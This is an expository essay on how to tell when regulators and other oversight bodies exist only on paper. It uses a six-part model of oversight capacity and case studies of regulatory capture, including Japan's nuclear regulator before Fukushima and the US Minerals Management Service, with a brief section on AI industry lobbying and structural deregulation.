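# Detecting oversight bodies that exist on paper but have lost the capacity to oversee

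## Formal existence and real capacity

An oversight body is an organisation whose job is to check the conduct of others, such as a regulator, inspectorate, company board, auditor or government testing institute. Each has a formal side, which includes its name, legal mandate, offices and list of duties, and some actual ability to find and stop the breaches it exists to catch. A regulator may keep its whole formal side for decades after losing most of that ability, and outsiders may not notice until something goes wrong. Scholars of regulation have argued about such cases since at least the 1950s. The subject now matters for artificial intelligence too, because governments and AI companies have recently set up bodies to oversee the technology, and a new body can look complete on paper before anyone knows whether it works.

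Richard Olney gave an early account of nominal oversight in a letter to the railroad president Charles Perkins on 28 December 1892. Olney, a prominent corporate attorney who would soon become attorney general of the United States, advised against seeking repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. He thought the railroads should instead keep and use the Interstate Commerce Commission, the five-year-old federal railroad regulator established by the Act. The courts had already narrowed the Commission's functions, and Olney thought what remained suited the railroads well because it satisfied the public demand for government supervision while the supervision itself was "almost entirely nominal". He also expected the Commission to lean further towards the railroads' view as it aged, and so to shield the companies from hostile legislation.

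Scholars have repeatedly cited the letter as evidence that the railroads controlled their regulator, and it has also been raised on the Senate floor. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) object that the letter cannot support that conclusion, because it records one observer's prediction and gives no direct evidence of what the Commission later did. The observer may also have had an interest in the matter. They compare the letter to neighbours' reports that a murder victim argued with his son a few days before the killing, which give the police a reason to investigate the son but are not grounds for convicting him.

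Olney made two claims that need different checks. He said the courts had cut back the Commission's powers, which a historian can test against the rulings. He also predicted that its members would come to sympathise with the railroads, and testing that means reading the Commission's later decisions. An oversight body can fail because it lacks the legal power to act, because its members don't want to act, or for several other reasons.

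### The six parts of capacity

Capacity here means the ability to find and stop the breaches an oversight body exists to catch. It has six parts. Authority is the legal right to examine conduct and act on it. Access is the ability to reach the sites, records and people where a breach would show. Resources are the staff, money and equipment needed to look. Understanding is the skill to recognise a breach that is in plain view. Willingness is the readiness to report and pursue it. Effect is whether the conduct stops as a result of the finding.

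In any single case, each part is useful only if the ones before it have worked. Suppose an inspectorate oversees industrial boilers, and 1,000 factories are running theirs above the permitted pressure. At first, each part succeeds nine times in ten, given that the earlier parts succeeded. Some years later, boiler design has changed and the inspectors have never learned the new design, so understanding succeeds only one time in ten.

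| Part of capacity | What has to happen | Cases still on course, working body | Cases still on course, understanding at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | The law covers this boiler | 900 | 900 |
| Access | Inspectors can get in and see the gauges | 810 | 810 |
| Resources | Someone has time to visit | 729 | 729 |
| Understanding | The inspector sees that the pressure is too high | 656 | 73 |
| Willingness | The inspectorate pursues the case | 590 | 66 |
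| Effect | The factory lowers the pressure | 531 | 59 |

The working inspectorate stops about 53% of the breaches (0.9 to the sixth power), a modest result for a body with no serious weakness. The later inspectorate stops about 6%, although five of its six parts work as well as before. The number of dangerous boilers it puts right has fallen by a factor of nine, but a reviewer who graded the parts separately and took the average would report a decline only from 0.90 to 0.77, which suggests a body that needs some attention. If all six parts had slipped to 0.77, giving the same average, the inspectorate would still stop about 20%.

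Strength in the other parts cannot make up for the weak one. Even if the other five were perfect, this inspectorate would stop only 10% of breaches, because a product of probabilities never exceeds its smallest factor. Raising resources from 0.9 to 1 would increase the share of breaches it stops from 5.9% to 6.6%, while raising understanding from 0.1 to 0.5 would increase it to about 30%. So a budget increase, the remedy politicians can most easily announce, may do almost nothing for a body whose main weakness is not a lack of resources.

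The final figure is the same whichever part is at 0.1, but an outsider sees something different in each case. An inspectorate without access produces few findings, while one without effect may publish hundreds of correct findings and the boilers still keep running.

The numbers are invented, and the model is simplified, so a real body may do better or worse than it predicts. A single event can damage several parts at once. A pay freeze that drives out senior inspectors, for example, also removes their understanding and perhaps some of the confidence needed to pursue a large firm. But people outside the body can make up for some of its weaknesses. A boiler operator may phone the inspectorate with information that no inspector had found, and a newspaper may give a report the effect that the inspectorate could not. The calculation also leaves out breaches that firms avoid because they fear a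 visit. None of these limitations justifies judging a body by how many of its parts look sound.

### What makes a body hollow

An oversight body is hollow when it keeps its formal mandate but at least one part of its capacity has fallen so far that the body would no longer do its job. In structural deregulation, for instance, a government weakens an agency's staff, leadership, funding, expertise or reputation without changing its statute.

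The definition concerns what a body would do if a breach occurred. An inspectorate can therefore be hollow for years in which nothing goes wrong, and a record free of incidents is poor evidence either way. How much capacity a body can lose before it counts as hollow depends on its job. Stopping a fifth of minor labelling offences may be worth the money, but stopping only a fifth of serious faults in nuclear reactors would be unacceptable. Setting the threshold takes judgement that no formula can replace, so people who call a body hollow should state what level of performance they would consider adequate.

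Four other kinds of body can resemble a hollow one. The first is an overseer that a legislature has openly abolished, as the United States did with the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had controlled which airlines could enter the market. Because everyone can see that the protection is gone, people don't keep relying on it, as they do with a hollow body, and those who want it back know what to ask for.

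A body may also be weak by design. An ombudsman with power only to recommend is doing its whole job when it recommends, and any complaint about its weakness is a complaint about the statute. The Commission that Olney described is harder to classify. If Olney was right, Congress meant it to supervise railroads, and judges then reduced its powers while its name and the public's belief in it stayed the same. That would make it closer to a hollow body than to one weak by design, because it lost authority while its mandate remained in place.

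Some oversight bodies are inactive by design. A panel that meets only after a serious accident will hold no meetings, publish no reports and spend very little between accidents, so its capacity can't be judged from its inactivity. Its capacity depends on whether it could convene competent members, with a right to the evidence, when such an accident happens.

Even a working oversight body sometimes makes mistakes. On the figures above, the working inspectorate misses 47% of breaches and the hollow one 94%, so the hollow body is only about twice as likely to miss any given breach. One miss should therefore raise suspicion only a little, though after a disaster an angry public often treats it as proof. A run of misses is much stronger evidence. If five breaches occurred and the chance of missing each was independent of the others, the working body would miss all five about 2% of the time and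 the hollow one about 74%. Even then, the run would show only that the body fails, not why. To blame capture by industry, Carpenter and Moss require a contestable account of the public interest, a shift of policy away from it, and industry intent and action behind the shift.

### Bodies that never had the capacity

An oversight body that has lost its capacity most closely resembles one that never worked. Both may have equally complete statutes and organisation charts, and an outsider may be unable to tell them apart on a given day.

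The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that many organisations survive for reasons other than doing their work well. They separated an organisation's formal structure, meaning its departments, positions, programmes and stated goals, from what its staff do all day. Much of the structure, they proposed, comes from shared beliefs about what a proper organisation contains. They called these beliefs myths because people take them for granted without checking whether the structures produce results. For example, having a safety department makes a company much less likely to look negligent to courts, insurers and its own workers, whether or not the department prevents any accidents. Adopting the expected structures gives an organisation legitimacy, which brings it money and a better chance of survival.

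Such an organisation has a reason to avoid close inspection, internal or external, because it would expose the gap between the formal structure and the actual work. Meyer and Rowan called the usual solution decoupling. Managers keep goals vague, avoid collecting data on results and turn evaluation into a ceremony. Hospitals, for example, count patients treated rather than patients cured. Instead of checking, staff and outsiders assume that people are doing their jobs and politely overlook signs to the contrary. Meyer and Rowan called this a logic of confidence and good faith. The outsiders include accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government departments, which tend to accept credentials and stated aims at face value.

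An inspectorate may itself have a formal structure that does not reflect its actual work, and the ministry or legislature that ought to check it may politely avoid looking closely. Oversight bodies are also more prone to this problem than most organisations. Meyer and Rowan described a range from organisations whose output customers can easily judge to organisations that depend on confidence, and they counted government bureaucracies among those whose output is hard to appraise. A safety regulator's output is largely accidents that do not happen, which nobody can inspect.

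Meyer and Rowan's argument is theoretical. It consists of six propositions and some suggestions for testing them, with examples drawn mainly from schools, hospitals and firms, and it contains no measurements of inspectorates. They did not regard decoupling as fraud. They thought committed staff often make things work informally behind the official structure, and they took no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society better or worse overall. A gap between the official structure and the practice is therefore a reason to look at the practice, because inspectors who ignore the manual may be catching more breaches than they would by following it.

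Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2010) took up the idea in *Capability Traps* to explain why so many governments adopt modern institutions and get so little from them. They used the term isomorphic mimicry ("isomorphic" means having the same shape) for copying the outward forms of working institutions in a way that hides a lack of function. They presented mimicry as a technique, not as the reason a state is weak. The reasons for weakness may be as varied as the reasons for robbing banks, they observed, but the methods of robbery are fewer and easier to recognise. An organisation can earn legitimacy by showing results or by resembling organisations that get results elsewhere. Where lenders, aid agencies and ministers reward resemblance, it is the easier option. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2013) added that such techniques let a government gain time and deflect pressure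 to improve. The earlier paper acknowledged that copying sometimes works, since washing one's hands reduces infection even for people who have no idea why.

In *Overcoming the limits of institutional reform in Uganda*, Andrews and Bategeka (2013) reviewed three decades of reform, including an Inspectorate of Government Act, an Anti-Corruption Act and a procurement law that they rank among the most advanced in the world. In 2011 Global Integrity, a think tank that rates countries on anti-corruption law and practice, gave Uganda's legal framework 98 points out of 100, the highest score of any country. The United States got 90. Uganda scored 51 for carrying out its laws, a gap of 47 points, compared with 30 in Kenya.

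The procurement regulator's record illustrates that gap. By 2012 it had conducted 329 audits in 221 government agencies over about nine years. It wanted every contract to have complete records, but only 17% did in 2011/12, and the best figure in the preceding years was 32%. Its own 2010 survey found that suppliers were spending up to 20% of a contract's value on bribes, compared with 10% two years earlier. Its complaints procedure drew only about 30 complaints a year, possibly because bidders feared losing future work.

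Much of this bad news came from the regulator itself, so its staff could evidently see much of what was wrong. The regulator seems to have been weak near the end of the chain, in having an effect, although two officials from donor organisations also wanted its audits to cover more of the spending. Other Ugandan bodies failed earlier in the chain. The government set up a National Fraud Squad in 1996 to investigate corruption in ministries and state companies, but researchers cited by Andrews and Bategeka describe a unit short of equipment, with limited capacities and little incentive to work accountably. Some district procurement units existed in name but had no staff.

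Global Integrity's two ratings are based on different sets of questions, so subtracting one from the other gives only a rough comparison, and corruption can persist for reasons that no inspectorate controls. Andrews and Bategeka accept that readers may doubt any one indicator. They base their argument on finding the same pattern in five areas of government, from tax to the civil service, which is more persuasive than the 47-point gap alone.

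### Too much weight too soon

Mimicry explains how an empty form survives. Pritchett and colleagues paired it with a second mechanism, premature load bearing, in which a new body with some real capacity loses it early because it is given more than it can handle. They compared this to driving a heavy truck over the scaffolding for a bridge. The scaffolding may look much like a bridge, but it collapses under the truck and the builders have to start again.

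The mechanism depends on a distinction between capability under ideal conditions and robustness, which is how much of that capability survives stress. An army can look impressive on parade and break up under modest pressure in battle. For civil servants, stress is the difference between what they would gain by doing the job properly and by not doing it. Pritchett and colleagues illustrated this with customs. An importer has little reason to offer a bribe when the tariff is low and uniform. If the tariff is high, with fine distinctions between goods and many exemptions, the importer has a strong reason to offer one, and the official can easily oblige because it is hard for anyone to verify afterwards which category a shipment belonged in.

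Pritchett and colleagues thought that an organisation's performance often collapses under rising stress rather than declining gradually, because each official's conduct depends on what colleagues are doing. In their account, officials can stay honest until most of their colleagues are dishonest, at which point honesty becomes pointless. After a collapse, the organisation may keep functioning but serve a different purpose, such as collecting payments from the people it was supposed to regulate. They offered the idea of a sharp threshold as a conjecture, illustrated with curves that were not based on data. If correct, it would make an inspectorate's early years unusually dangerous, especially when it must police a whole industry from the start and the firms have a great deal to lose.

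It would also explain why the common repairs disappoint. Officials can rewrite the policy, train the staff, add money or have donors run a separate unit alongside the failing one. Training raises what the staff could do in ideal conditions, but it does not keep them working when a bribe is worth a year's salary. Separate units often succeed, but they use so much money and talent that nobody can extend them to the rest of the organisation.

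### Telling a loss from an absence

Showing that an oversight body has lost its capacity requires evidence that it once found and stopped breaches, such as old case files, sanctions after which firms changed their conduct, or testimony from former inspectors. It also requires comparable evidence that the body would not find and stop breaches of similar difficulty today. A claim that a body never had the capacity depends on evidence from its founding and early years about whether anyone filled the posts, whether inspectors received equipment and rights of entry, and whether any finding changed what a regulated party did. One well-documented early success is enough to refute the broad claim that the body never had any capacity, but it is consistent with a claim of loss, which assumes that the body was once capable.

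The Uganda Revenue Authority, though a tax collector rather than an oversight body, illustrates the difference between never having had capacity and losing it. Tax revenue rose from about 7% of national income in the late 1980s to about 11% in 1998, which Andrews and Bategeka call one of the most impressive increases in the world at the time. It then stayed between 11% and 13% for most of the following decade and more, while surveys found a widespread belief that the authority's officials were corrupt. The early rise is strong evidence that the authority once worked. The plateau is weaker evidence that it later lost capacity, because collections did not fall. Andrews and Bategeka suspect that after the first few years attention shifted from raising revenue to maintaining an impressive façade. This is plausible, but the revenue figures alone would also fit an authority that had reached the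 limit of what it could collect.

The procurement regulator's figures show that complete records fell from 32% of contracts to 17% in three years. The fall was real, but the system was already failing when it began. Andrews and Bategeka conclude that officials had never followed the procedures well. A reader who saw only the two percentages might wrongly infer that the system had once worked.

These two kinds of failure need different remedies. If a body once worked, reformers can identify which part failed, remove the cause and draw on what survives, including precedents, manuals and retired staff who remember how the work was done. If it never worked, returning its former budget or powers will not give it the capacity to oversee. The analysis by Pritchett and colleagues suggests starting with tasks the body can already perform under pressure and adding more as it succeeds. They admit that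 this approach is professionally unattractive, because it means asking for less than the best model abroad. It is also slow. Using four measures of state capability, they estimated that a country improving as fast as the twenty fastest would need about 15 years on average to rise one standard deviation, which is roughly a country's typical distance from the average. Those figures describe whole governments, and a single agency might improve faster.

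Some cases fit neither description neatly, because capacity is relative to a task. An inspectorate may keep the same number of inspectors, with the same skills and powers, while the industry it watches triples in size or changes its technology. The inspectorate has then lost capacity, but a review of its staffing and budget over time would show no decline. Detecting the loss requires comparing the inspectorate with the industry.

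## Regulatory capture

An industry can weaken its overseer by turning it to the industry's own purposes, which scholars call regulatory capture. Capture mainly damages willingness, one of the six parts of capacity. Captured inspectors may have every legal power, visit every site and recognise every breach, and still not pursue what they find. After a disaster, commentators often blame capture before anyone has gathered evidence for it.

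### From Huntington to Stigler

In 1952 the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that the Interstate Commerce Commission had come to depend on the railroads for political support and was losing its vigour. His article, "The Marasmus of the ICC" (marasmus is a medical term for wasting away), was an influential early account of regulatory capture. In 1955 Marver Bernstein extended the idea to regulatory commissions in general, arguing that a commission starts out zealous, loses the public's attention and ends up protecting the firms it was set up to control. Both accounts drew on the Olney letter.

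The economist George Stigler proposed in 1971 that industries acquire regulation and that it mainly serves them from the start. On this view, overseers never had the capacity to protect the public that Huntington and Bernstein described them losing. Stigler's examples included occupational licensing, which keeps newcomers out of a trade, and state limits on the weight of trucks. Legislatures had passed most of these rules, so nobody had needed to corrupt an agency.

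Stigler also proposed detecting capture by seeing who gains from a regulation and inferring its real purpose from that. Carpenter and Moss object that this makes capture far too easy to find because, as the economist Roger Noll pointed out, any regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners will almost always succeed. They also discuss American limits on cotton dust in factories. Large textile firms stopped asking for changes once they had complied, and the economist Kip Viscusi inferred that they valued the rule as a barrier to new competitors. But the rule might also have survived because American institutions make any law hard to change, or because the public supported it. Carpenter (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, makes the same complaint about several generations of research. Many studies found that agencies' decisions matched an industry's wishes, but few ruled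 out other explanations, such as the industry and the public wanting the same thing.

### What a claim of capture has to show

Carpenter and Moss define regulatory capture as an industry deliberately and repeatedly turning a regulation or its enforcement away from the public interest and towards its own. They use "industry" for convenience, since a trade union or a campaign group could do the same. Anyone claiming capture therefore needs to give an account of the public interest that others can dispute, show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended the shift and acted to bring it about.

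A claim of capture needs an account of the public interest that critics could challenge and prove wrong. Without one, "captured" may mean only that the speaker dislikes the policy. Carpenter and Moss do not choose between the main candidates, the repeated decisions of democratic majorities and the calculations of welfare economics. Carpenter later suggested, in the online publication ProMarket, using statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. An investigator can then compare the regulator's conduct with the law it is supposed to carry out.

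It must also be plausible that the industry's action caused an appreciable part of the shift. Showing that firms had a motive or benefited is not enough, because nearly every regulated firm has a motive, and firms can benefit from an official's mistake, from coincidence or from a rule that also serves the public.

Few cases meet all three parts of the test for capture. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, the abolished airline regulator, comes closest among American examples. Critics argued that it met all three, and in 1975 a Justice Department official told a Senate subcommittee that regulatory agencies had generally used their discretion in favour of the firms they regulated. But Carpenter and Moss still consider the proof of industry action and intent elusive.

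### Degrees and directions of capture

Capture can be strong or weak, depending on whether the regulation is still worth having. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter express the difference as an inequality. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, C the value lost to capture, and η the smallest net benefit that would justify keeping the policy. Capture is weak if B − K − C ≥ η, and strong otherwise.

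Suppose a regulation brings $100 million of benefits at a cost of $40 million. Capture that destroys $30 million of value is weak, because the public still gains $30 million. Capture that destroys $70 million is strong, because the public would be $10 million better off without the regulation. If the regulation had cost $95 million, a loss of only $10 million would be strong capture. The labels therefore describe the net benefit left for the public, not how much influence the industry has.

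For the same reason, a diagnosis of weak capture does not show that a body can still oversee effectively. The boiler inspectorate that stops only 6% of breaches might still prevent enough harm to justify its cost. If capture had caused its decline, that capture would count as weak even though the inspectorate could no longer oversee effectively.

Capture can also push regulation in opposite directions. Huntington, Bernstein and Stigler worried mostly about firms that use regulation to shut out rivals. A regulator captured this way may be very active, inspecting newcomers and enforcing its rules strictly against them. In corrosive capture, firms instead get the rules or their enforcement weakened to reduce their compliance costs. Moss and Carpenter think corrosive capture is probably much more common now, partly because so much modern regulation concerns health, safety and the environment,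 where firms usually want less regulation. It is also more likely to produce an overseer that exists only on paper, since the mandate can survive while enforcement weakens.

Weaker regulation alone is not evidence of corrosive capture. Carpenter and Moss think a case for capture is more plausible when the regulator relaxed the rules on its own initiative than when elected politicians did so openly, because voters can respond to what politicians do. For example, two American banking regulators exempted the banks they supervised from state mortgage laws through rulings in the 1990s and early 2000s.

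### Cultural capture

Regulators may also favour an industry because they have sincerely come to share its views. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, calls this cultural capture and describes three routes. Regulators are more easily persuaded by people they regard as members of their own group (identity), by people they look up to (status), and by people they know socially (relationships). A lobbyist who went to the same law school as a regulator, earns several times as much, and has children at the same school as the regulator's may benefit from all three.

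Kwak supports these mechanisms with experiments from psychology and economics. In one, officers training in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than they trusted other officers, although the platoons had been formed at random. In another, experimenters labelled some participants "stars", supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz but in fact almost at random, and other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. These results show that group membership and status can influence people who have no rational reason to respond to them, but not how much either influenced banking policy, where officials have months to think, lawyers to consult and opponents who challenge their arguments.

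Kwak's evidence from finance is more anecdotal. From 2009 to mid-2010, 148 former employees of American financial regulators registered as lobbyists, so officials were often dealing with people who had recently done their job or whose job they might hold next. In 2010, staff setting up a new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial institution. An executive from another office mistook an employee of the institution's regulator for one of the visitors, and the employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

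One lawsuit shows why such influence is hard to prove. In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over credit card late fees. While the case was under way, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, Citibank's main regulator, proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. Under federal law, that meant only South Dakota, where Citibank had based its card business, could limit them. Twenty-five states supported Smiley and fifteen supported Citibank, and the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and ruled for the bank. The regulator's intervention looks like a favour to Citibank. But, as Kwak concedes, freeing banks from fifty sets of fee rules arguably makes credit cheaper, and the regulator may have thought it was reading the statute correctly. The losses of the later financial crisis do not settle whether deregulation was against the public interest, because a policy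 can turn out badly and still have been reasonable given what people could have known at the time.

In the blog post *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, Kwak (2013) said the hard part of writing the chapter was separating cultural capture from ordinary ideology. An official who believes in free markets may have picked up the belief from bankers or held it since university. Kwak accepts that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture determined a policy.

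### Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three of its reactors suffered core damage. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the plant, and the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated it. Japan's parliament, the National Diet, appointed an independent commission, which interviewed 1,167 people and could demand documents. The commission reported its findings in *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012).

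The commission found that the regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. NISA also knew that TEPCO had made no preparations for this, but gave it no specific instructions. NISA had asked for a check of the plant's earthquake resistance, then tacitly accepted long delays. When the earthquake struck, TEPCO had carried out none of the required reinforcement on the three reactors that later failed.

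The commission found that NISA had told the operators they did not need to plan for station blackout, a total loss of the alternating current that runs a plant's cooling systems. NISA's reasons were that a blackout was improbable and that other safeguards existed. It then asked the operators themselves to write the report explaining why such planning was unnecessary. The commission obtained the evidence only by using its legal power to demand it, after NISA had failed to respond to several requests.

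TEPCO expected new rules to interfere with running its plants and weaken its position in lawsuits, so it fought them and drew out negotiations through the Federation of Electric Power Companies, the industry's lobbying association. The commission found that revisions to the earthquake guidelines had been "neutered", and called the relationship between the industry and its regulators a typical example of regulatory capture.

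The claim that NISA was captured is fairly strong by Carpenter and Moss's standard. It clearly defines the public interest as protecting people from a foreseeable nuclear accident, and critics can test that definition against foreign safety standards. The shift in policy is a little harder to show, because NISA mainly failed to tighten rules as knowledge advanced. But the weakened guidelines and the postponed reinforcement definitely departed from what safety required. The industry's actions and motives are also on record.

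It is less certain how much of the failure the industry caused. NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. NISA and the operators had both publicly insisted that the plants were safe, so each had its own reasons to avoid new rules that might suggest otherwise. The commission also blamed NISA's lack of expertise, and said TEPCO obeyed the ministry even while weakening the rules. Its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, traced the disaster to Japanese habits of obedience and reluctance to question authority, and added that other Japanese people in the same positions might well have done the same. If so, NISA might have failed even without the lobbying. But Carpenter and Moss require only that industry action plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift, and the evidence supports that.

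### The Minerals Management Service before Deepwater Horizon

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), an American agency with about 1,600 staff, leased offshore land to oil companies, regulated their drilling and collected the government's share of the revenue. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped.

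Many observers already blamed the Minerals Management Service (MMS) for the Deepwater Horizon disaster. A columnist in the *Wall Street Journal* called it a "rubber stamp for BP", the company that had leased the rig. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency* (2017) listed the industry's long exploitation of a weak agency among the causes. The government split up MMS within about a month of the explosion. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) noted that this decision implied that separating revenue collection from regulation would have made the accident less likely.

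Improper ties between an agency's employees and the industry are a good reason to investigate, but they do not show that gifts bought weaker safety rules. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that employees of the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had accepted parties, trips and event tickets from oil companies, and that two had had sexual relationships with industry contacts. Carrigan (2014) grants in *Captured by Disaster* that at first glance MMS was perhaps the clearest case of capture in recent history. But the 2008 reports mainly concerned a unit of about 50 people that collected royalties in the form of oil and gas and did not regulate drilling. Other allegations did involve inspectors, at an office in Louisiana.

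Carrigan looked instead at what elected politicians had asked of the agency. In the dissertation behind this work, *Structured to Fail*, Carrigan (2012) found little sign that revenue collection had distorted safety regulation. The staff who collected revenue and those who regulated safety worked in different places, on different tasks, with little contact. Leasing and safety regulation were much more closely connected, and their aims could conflict. Carrigan argued that the agency so often resolved this conflict in favour of drilling because Congress, successive presidents and much of the public wanted it to.

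The record of congressional hearings fits this account. In *Reform in Real Time*, Carrigan counted the hearings at which MMS staff testified. Twenty-two of those held between 1982 and 1995 included a substantial discussion of offshore regulation. Only one held between 1996 and 2009 dealt with regulation to any important extent, and it was mostly about drilling on land. Meanwhile, Congress passed laws to encourage offshore production or increase the revenue from it. A 2006 law directed MMS to try to lease 8.3 million acres in the Gulf within a year, nearly 70% of which had been closed to drilling. The Clinton administration encouraged the agency to cooperate more with the firms it regulated.

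Public opinion moved the same way. In an April 1990 Gallup poll, Americans said by nearly four to one that protecting the environment should come before economic growth. By early 2010, growth was ahead by 15 percentage points. A good safety record probably contributed. Offshore operations spilled about 121,000 barrels in the 35 years to 2009, compared with more than 430,000 in the ten years before that. Less than three weeks before the explosion, President Obama said that oil rigs "generally don't cause spills".

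Carrigan's evidence seriously weakens the simple story in which oil companies corrupted an agency against everyone else's wishes, but it doesn't rule out capture. Carpenter and Moss's definition covers laws as well as agencies, and the oil industry also supported the expansion of drilling, so some of the political pressure may have started with the companies. The polls also asked about growth and the environment in general. Someone who wanted more offshore oil in 2010 may still have expected the government to check that the wells were safe.

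| What a claim of capture has to show | NISA | MMS |
|---|---|---|
| A contestable account of the public interest | Met: protection from a foreseeable nuclear accident | Available, but disputed: politicians and much of the public wanted more drilling |
| A shift of policy away from it and towards the industry | Largely met: weakened earthquake guidelines and postponed reinforcement | Partly met: policy moved towards the industry, but whether it left the public interest depends on the account chosen |
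| Industry action and intent that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift | Met, though NISA's ministry and its lack of expertise also contributed | Not shown: gifts and close contacts are on record, but political demand may explain the shift |

The right remedy depends on the cause. New staff and strict rules on gifts might have helped if oil companies had corrupted MMS. But if politicians were demanding more drilling, they could have demanded the same of any successor, and Carrigan doubted that a single-purpose regulator would have acted very differently. Congressional interest in offshore regulation revived after the spill, with 13 hearings in 2010, but there were only three in 2012. None of this shows that MMS was doing its job, since an agency can also lose its capacity to oversee because elected politicians want it to.

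### Is the standard too strict?

Requiring proof of intent may exclude some of the most effective influence. A company can win officials over through years of friendly contact without bribing or threatening anyone, and may leave no document that reveals a plan. The officials would sincerely deny being captured. Carpenter and Moss nevertheless apply the same test to cultural capture as to every other kind. A change in the intellectual climate counts only if it harmed the public and firms deliberately worked to produce it for their own benefit. Kwak thinks it would be a mistake to ignore influence merely because nobody can prove it, since a government that guards only against bribery leaves the other routes open.

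Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may lead investigators to miss real cases of capture, but they argue that finding capture where there is none is currently far more common and also does damage. In their view, people who see capture everywhere tend to conclude that nothing can be done about it, and often call for abolishing an agency when reform would be enough. Their volume gives the example of the Federal Radio Commission, which in 1927 refused to open more of the radio spectrum to broadcasting. Scholars had long attributed the refusal to existing stations protecting themselves from competition. David Moss and Jonathan Decker found essentially no evidence of this, and found that every major interest group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, had supported the decision.

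Examples like this show that over-diagnosis happens, but not that it is more common than under-diagnosis. Comparing their frequency would take a representative sample of agencies and a reliable way to identify the captured ones. Carpenter acknowledged in ProMarket that society has not even agreed on the warning signs of capture.

Demanding strong proof of capture makes the most sense when the proposed remedy is drastic, because abolishing a regulator that was only weakly captured would leave the public worse off. Some remedies would do little harm even to a regulator that was never captured, such as Kwak's suggestions of bringing in more varied experts and appointing a devil's advocate inside the agency to argue against the prevailing view. A reasonable suspicion should be enough to justify steps like these, but not to justify announcing that the regulator has been captured.

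### Industry influence on AI policy

Research on AI companies' influence has so far focused more on how they might capture regulators than on whether they have. Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about the channels of industry influence for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems policymakers consider at all, and 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, nine mentioned companies' control of information, and seven mentioned cultural capture through status. The experts worried mainly that regulation would be absent, weak or too focused on some goals at the expense of others, which is closer to corrosive capture than to the barriers against rivals that Stigler described. These are the impressions of a small group from an early period in AI policy,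 so the counts show which channels came to mind but don't measure how much each one changed policy.

Some of the AI industry's lobbying is on public record. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported spending $1.76 million on lobbying the US federal government in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. People also move between the industry and government. Michael Kratsios was US chief technology officer until 2021, then became an executive at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, and returned to government in 2025 to direct the White House's science and technology office.

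Lobbying figures are good evidence that a company acted, but not that it changed anything, and a company may lobby for stricter rules as well as weaker ones. A career like Kratsios's creates an opportunity for cultural capture, but it also brings technical knowledge into government, and the White House office advises on policy rather than overseeing AI companies. A shift in policy is the hardest thing to show for AI. Investigators could compare NISA's conduct with established safety standards abroad, but much AI policy is too new to have a settled standard. They could build a stronger case by tracing a particular proposal from first draft to final form, recording what companies asked for at each stage, and checking whether officials had other reasons for the changes they made.

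## Loss of money, staff and leadership

A government can disable an oversight body by leaving posts empty, withholding money or keeping a temporary caretaker in charge. It does not need to persuade the body's officials or change the statute that created it. The body usually loses resources first, but the damage can spread to any other part of its capacity. One American tribunal kept most of its organisation and lost only the legal power to decide.

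### Structural deregulation

*Structural Deregulation* (Freeman and Jacobs, 2021) gave this practice its name and defined it as the systematic undermining of an agency's ability to carry out its statutory mandate. The paper deals with its use by American presidents.

Most of the methods for weakening an agency are ordinary management decisions. A president can leave it understaffed or without a permanent head. Political appointees can ignore its experts, move its resources elsewhere, fill its employees' days with busywork or disparage it in public. Understaffing limits how much the agency can examine, and ignoring its experts weakens its understanding even if they all stay. A bad reputation makes it harder to recruit good replacements. Busywork may be the hardest to notice from outside, because employees who spend their time on pointless reports look productive.

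Each step may be small enough to defend on its own, and the combined effect may take years to become clear. Freeman and Jacobs thought the first Trump administration was perhaps the most extreme recent example, but they found earlier ones under Nixon and Reagan. The methods then ranged from impoundment (refusing to spend money that Congress has provided) to deliberate understaffing. They expected that a president of either party could use the same tools.

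Freeman and Jacobs contrasted structural deregulation with substantive deregulation, in which a government weakens or repeals particular rules. An agency that wants to repeal a safety rule must usually follow a public procedure, opponents can challenge the result in court, and the next administration can reverse the repeal fairly easily. A government can leave jobs vacant without public notice, and a successor who wants to restore the agency must rebuild it, which takes time away from governing. Freeman and Jacobs also excluded normal changes in enforcement priorities, which they expect to vary somewhat between administrations. A regulator that brings fewer cases because voters chose a less interventionist president has not necessarily undergone structural deregulation.

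### Why the law rarely reaches it

Freeman and Jacobs concluded that none of the provisions in American law that might forbid such weakening gives much protection against it. The Constitution requires the president to take care that the laws are faithfully executed. Even if that duty includes keeping agencies able to function, it is unclear whether a court could enforce it. The statutes that give agencies their duties mostly provide no basis for suing a president who undermines those agencies.

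The Administrative Procedure Act, the main law on how federal agencies make decisions, does not help much either. Courts generally do not apply it to the president. Its rulemaking requirements also exempt matters of agency management and personnel, which are the means of structural deregulation. Congress has passed narrower laws on the civil service, vacant posts and impoundment, but presidents can work around them. Freeman and Jacobs therefore looked mainly to Congress for a remedy.

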